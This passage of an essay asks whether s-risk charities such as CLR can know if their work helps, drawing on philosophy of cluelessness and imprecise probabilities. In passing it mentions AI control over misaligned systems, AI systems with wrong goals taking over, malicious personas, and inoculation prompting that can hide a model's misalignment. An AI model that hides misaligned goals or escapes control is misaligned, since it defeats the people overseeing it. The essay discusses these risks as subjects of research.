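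Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) uses a well-known puzzle about an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth about $33, and the same bet on black is worth between $0 and about $67.

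Mogensen knows of no better rule for such cases than the maximality rule, under which a person should prefer one option to another only if the first does better on every probability the evidence leaves open. Neither bet beats the other by this test, and in the invented example, promoting the idea doesn't beat doing nothing.

### Ways to backfire

Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came close to accepting premise 3 in 2021, when they described their best candidate interventions as either indirect or "non-robust". In the same review, CLR reported that some staff had begun studying decision-making under deep uncertainty, after long discussions of how efforts to shape the far future might do great unintended harm.

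Some of the possible harms are specific. Surrogate goals might encourage AI systems to make bolder demands. According to DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, safety research might make AI companies complacent, making humans more likely to lose power to AI systems. Such research might also make other catastrophes more likely, such as a war between great powers fought with new weapons.

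Advocacy for digital minds is a harder case because it could backfire even though it seems an obvious way to prevent suffering. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, grants that it could prevent atrocities against sentient AI systems and help humans and AI systems cooperate. But it could also win public sympathy for systems with dangerous goals and make them harder to control. A charity campaigning for this would see the same growth in readers, supporters and sympathetic policies whether it was helping or doing harm.

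CLR's experiments on spite have a similar problem. To learn which kinds of training make a model spiteful, researchers have to find training that does it, and someone who wanted an AI negotiator that frightens the other side could use the same training.

An unlikely backfire can also outweigh a project's benefits. Suppose a project makes a future run by a careless AI 4 percentage points less likely. It makes a future without suffering 3.9 points more likely and a future run by a malicious AI 0.1 points more likely. If the careless AI's future contains 100 units of suffering, the shift to a future without suffering prevents 3.9 units in expectation. The project still does net harm if the malicious AI's future contains more than 4,000 units. These numbers are invented, and nobody can look up whether an AI that aims to cause suffering would cause more than 40 times as much as an indifferent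 one.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of ignorance from a troubling one. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay some strangers by a few seconds. This changes when some of them conceive, and so which children are born and what those children do. Mogensen retells the story of a boy who pulled another from the Danube and later said that he had rescued Adolf Hitler.

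The effects of such accidents do not actually cancel out. Greaves points out that the sum of many independent random steps tends to drift from zero, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. With 10,000 effects, each worth plus or minus one unit, the total is on average about 80 units from zero, which could easily exceed the value of the help. The effects do cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does.

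Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it doesn't prevent us from choosing well. Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, different specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good.

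S-risk work fits this second description. A reason to think an intervention could backfire doesn't come with a matching reason to think inaction would cause the same harm. For example, some people think advocacy for digital minds could help dangerous AI systems win sympathy, but they have no matching reason to think silence would help those systems win it.

Mogensen concludes from the bednet case that someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child, while about $4,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life. But by one estimate Mogensen cites, lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, so a tiny unknown effect on that risk could outweigh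 the life saved.

Malaria charities and s-risk charities both have unknown long-run effects, but a malaria charity can also demonstrate a large benefit. An s-risk charity can't, because its intended benefit is itself one of those unknown effects.

Mogensen admits having no proof that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out. The argument relies on a strong intuition that our evidence is this poor, and Mogensen thinks the burden of proof should fall on anyone who denies this. Premise 3 is therefore plausible, but nobody has established it.

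Greaves is also unsure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people manage to decide without despair. This is a fair warning against paralysis, but a student who picks the wrong degree usually finds out within a year or two and can tell others, whereas s-risk researchers have no comparable way to discover their mistakes.

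### Effects that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni extends the argument to effects that no one has imagined. A person's awareness set contains the possibilities that person can list, and the "catch-all" contains everything else. DiGiovanni would call one strategy better than another only if its expected value is higher under every reasonable way of filling in the details, including those of the catch-all.

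DiGiovanni argues that the catch-all matters more because the known possibilities are not a fair sample of all possibilities. People who like to act may tend to think of reasons for acting, and members of a small community read the same things and pass on the same early assumptions. These biases could make an intervention look better or worse than it is, and no one knows by how much.

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, methods for keeping an AI system in check even if it has the wrong goals. In the example, work on control changes the chance that such systems take over and colonise space by between −2 and +1 percentage points. It changes the chance of a future run by relatively benevolent humans by between −0.5 and +1 points. DiGiovanni says these figures are made up, but argues that narrower ranges would be even more arbitrary.

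A later summary, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), concludes that impartial concern for everyone affected does not justify preferring any action to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, would still guide us. This is surprising because DiGiovanni also wrote CLR's agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and the conclusion applies to SPIs too. The agenda calls SPIs "unusually robust", but an intervention can depend less on unknown factors than its rivals do without our knowing whether its overall effect is good or bad.

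Bednets are hard to evaluate partly because people disagree about whether a larger population is good. S-risk charities that consider only how much suffering there will be don't have to settle that question, but they still have to predict what their work will cause.

### Settling for a best guess

An old reply to premise 3 is that a rational person must settle on a single number for each estimate, however poor the evidence. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes the procedure as estimating every long-term effect, adding up the results and choosing the option with the best total. Greaves allows that this may be right, while Mogensen calls it naive. If it is right, a charity always has a view on the direction of its net effect, because it always has a best guess.

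In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga argues that probabilities should be single numbers. In an example that Mogensen takes from Elga, one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet reverses those outcomes. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the claim's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet on its own could have an expected loss, so the maximality rule allows a person to turn down both.

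A charity could make the same mistake by vetting its projects one at a time. Suppose it has two projects, and can't tell whether either would do more good than harm. If each helps in exactly the futures where the other does harm, and the help is always larger than the harm, the two are safe together, yet the charity might reject both. Such pairs are probably rare, but the example shows that the maximality rule can be too cautious.

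Even if the reply succeeds, it does more to help the charity decide than to support the proxies. Suppose one trustee guesses that the idea in the invented example helps with probability 0.2 and harms with probability 0.15, and another guesses 0.15 and 0.2. The first puts the net effect of one adoption at +0.05 units, and the second puts it at −0.05. When both read in the annual review that uptake has doubled, their estimates move to +0.1 and −0.1, so they disagree more than before.

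DiGiovanni also credits Lewis with the argument that our intuitions about which action is better need only beat chance slightly. They may do so, but forecasters usually learn whether their intuitions beat chance by comparing them with results, and here the results cannot be observed.

Greaves and William MacAskill reject premise 3 more directly, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. The whole range would then lie above zero, and more work would be good news. But they are counting lives saved, which doesn't determine how much suffering the future contains.

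### Do the unknown effects cancel?

If unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, a charity can ignore them and go by the effects it knows about. This also challenges premise 3, because the charity would have fewer effects to weigh.

Unknown biases sometimes cancel out. Mogensen describes a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. You don't know your coin's bias, but you can say that the chance of heads is exactly one half because you know how the coins are paired. Nobody knows anything comparable about the unimagined effects of promoting surrogate goals.

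DiGiovanni adds that a discovery would upset the balance. A researcher who learns of a new way for an idea to backfire has some reason to suspect there are others, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for more optimism about the remaining unknowns were exactly as strong.

Cancellation therefore deals with accidents, such as which researchers happen to sit together at a workshop, but not with a danger that someone has a particular reason to expect. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If so, the accidents might be a problem too.

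Another way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 2 and judge an action only by the effects one can weigh. DiGiovanni thinks people who do this should arguably work on near-term causes. This approach would be an odd defence of an s-risk charity, since it sets aside the effects the charity exists to influence.

### Good strategies for unpredictable futures

In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (2022), Magnus Vinding of CRS argues that people can be less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes. Chess players can't foresee how a game will unfold, he notes, but they know not to lose pieces without good reason. Politicians and engineers also manage with sensible rules of thumb. If this carries over to s-risks, premise 3 fails, because a charity could know that a strategy helps without predicting its particular effects.

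Vinding concedes that these examples have narrow aims, and that strategic uncertainty should grow when the aim covers all sentient beings over very long periods. But strategic uncertainty plausibly remains smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. In many video games, for example, gathering resources and strengthening one's position would remain good advice however large the map became.

The chess analogy is limited because chess games end, and players trust their rules of thumb because generations of them have seen who won. Vinding's more modest claim, that strategies are less uncertain than outcomes, is too weak to help the proxies. If general knowledge of strategy narrowed the invented range from between −0.15 and 0.25 to between −0.05 and 0.15, there would be less uncertainty, as Vinding claims, but the effect could still be positive or negative.

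Vinding recommends three strategies: building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation. Promoting concern for suffering could backfire in the conflicts that CLR studies, because threats to create suffering would become more effective if the people behind powerful AI systems cared much more about it. It may well do more good than harm overall, but judging that requires the kind of weighing that premise 3 is about. Promoting cooperation is safer in this respect because it doesn't give anyone a new concern to exploit.

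### Keeping options open

A charity might also say that it doesn't need to know the sign of its effect yet, because it can save money, train people and do research now, then act when somebody understands the problem better. This challenges premise 2, because a rise in the number of researchers could be good news before anyone knows which projects they should work on.

Waiting to learn whether an idea does good or harm is valuable. Suppose a charity thinks an idea's net effect is equally likely to be +0.25 or −0.15 units. Promoting it now yields 0.05 units on average. If the charity first learns which effect the idea has and promotes it only if it is good, the average rises to 0.125. Even if the delay halved the benefit, the average would be 0.0625, which is still better than promoting it now.

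The calculation assumes that the charity will learn the direction of the effect, and that it can leave the option unused until then. Money in a bank account meets the second condition fairly well, though a charity that saves may miss an opportunity that won't come again. People meet it less well because the charity doesn't control the decisions of the researchers it trains, as Kokotajlo's move from CLR to OpenAI and then to the Senate hearing shows. A growing movement may also act before anyone knows whether its effect is good or bad, and published papers are also hard to take back.

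So the reply works best for savings and for research into the direction of the effect. It supports training researchers only to the extent that they do that research or will use its results, and the number of researchers alone doesn't show whether they meet either condition.

None of these replies refutes premise 3, but the premise may be too sweeping. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, objects that it is unclear how coarse our understanding must be before a best guess deserves no trust. DiGiovanni would draw the line where the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Projects could fall on either side of such a line, so a charity has reason to examine each one separately.

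### Strategic readiness

In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began work on "strategic readiness", which it describes as understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risk. The methods include scenario planning, modelling the effects of interventions, and "nearcasting", which means working out what to do assuming powerful AI arrives soon in a world much like today's.

For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to identify the conditions under which it would be safe to apply its work on personas and SPIs. It would analyse how each might backfire and monitor which real-world developments would indicate that it was time to apply them. It hoped to hire one researcher for this. DiGiovanni's short memo on robustness, based on a framework by Anni Leskelä, sets out the central distinction.

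DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. Every intervention aims to change some target, such as how often AI systems behave maliciously. *Outcome robustness* means that changing the target in the intended direction would be good overall. *Implementation robustness* means that the intervention would change the target as intended, without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

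DiGiovanni warns that people easily check whether an intervention changes its target as intended and forget to check whether it helps overall. The heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, for example, suppressed arrhythmias as intended but increased deaths among patients.

CLR's work on malicious personas does well on outcome robustness, because it is hard to think of many futures in which more sadistic AI systems would mean less suffering. However, DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether it would be better for humans or for AI systems with the wrong goals to colonise space, so a project that aimed only to put humans in charge would fail on outcome robustness.

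Implementation is the harder test for the persona work. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can hide misalignment, so a developer reassured by clean results might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. For a donor who wants to know whether the work helps or harms, that finding is more useful than knowing that Anthropic uses the technique.

This kind of evidence is about mechanisms, or how an intervention produces its effects. The table again uses the invented ranges, in which an adopted idea helps with probability 0.1 to 0.3 and harms with probability 0.05 to 0.25.

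| What the charity learns | What changes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many developers have adopted the idea | Both ends of the range double | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| The idea works in realistic negotiations | It helps with probability 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| AI systems do not raise their demands because of it | It harms with probability 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| There is a new way for it to backfire | It harms with probability 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

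Only the third finding, which rules out harm, shows the direction of the effect. Showing that the idea works is useful, but its overall effect could still be negative. S-risk charities therefore have most to gain from experiments designed to make their own ideas fail, such as a test of whether negotiators become more aggressive once they expect a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

The last finding widens the range, even though the charity has learned something important. If reviewers treated narrower ranges as success, they would penalize the researcher who found the problem. A better record would list each way the work might backfire, the test that could rule it out, and the result.

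Activity can indirectly contribute evidence about the direction of the effect. Lukas Finnveden was able to find a flaw in an SPI algorithm because CLR's researchers had published the algorithm. A developer that examines an idea carefully before adopting it also provides some evidence that the idea works, though it will mostly have checked whether the idea suits its products. In both cases the evidence comes from the checking, so a charity could report what its readers and adopters checked instead of how many readers and adopters it had.

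No test can rule out a backfire that nobody has thought of, but a charity could roughly estimate how many it has missed. It could borrow the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake from how often they catch the same ones twice. Suppose two teams separately list the ways surrogate goals could do harm. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all the ways. The total would then be about 20. The teams have found 16 of these, so they have missed about 4.

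The method assumes that the teams think independently. Two teams from CLR would probably miss many of the same dangers, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. A team of diplomats, security specialists or hostile critics would make a better second list. Even then, the estimate would give only the number of missing dangers, and one of the missing four could be worse than the other 16 combined.
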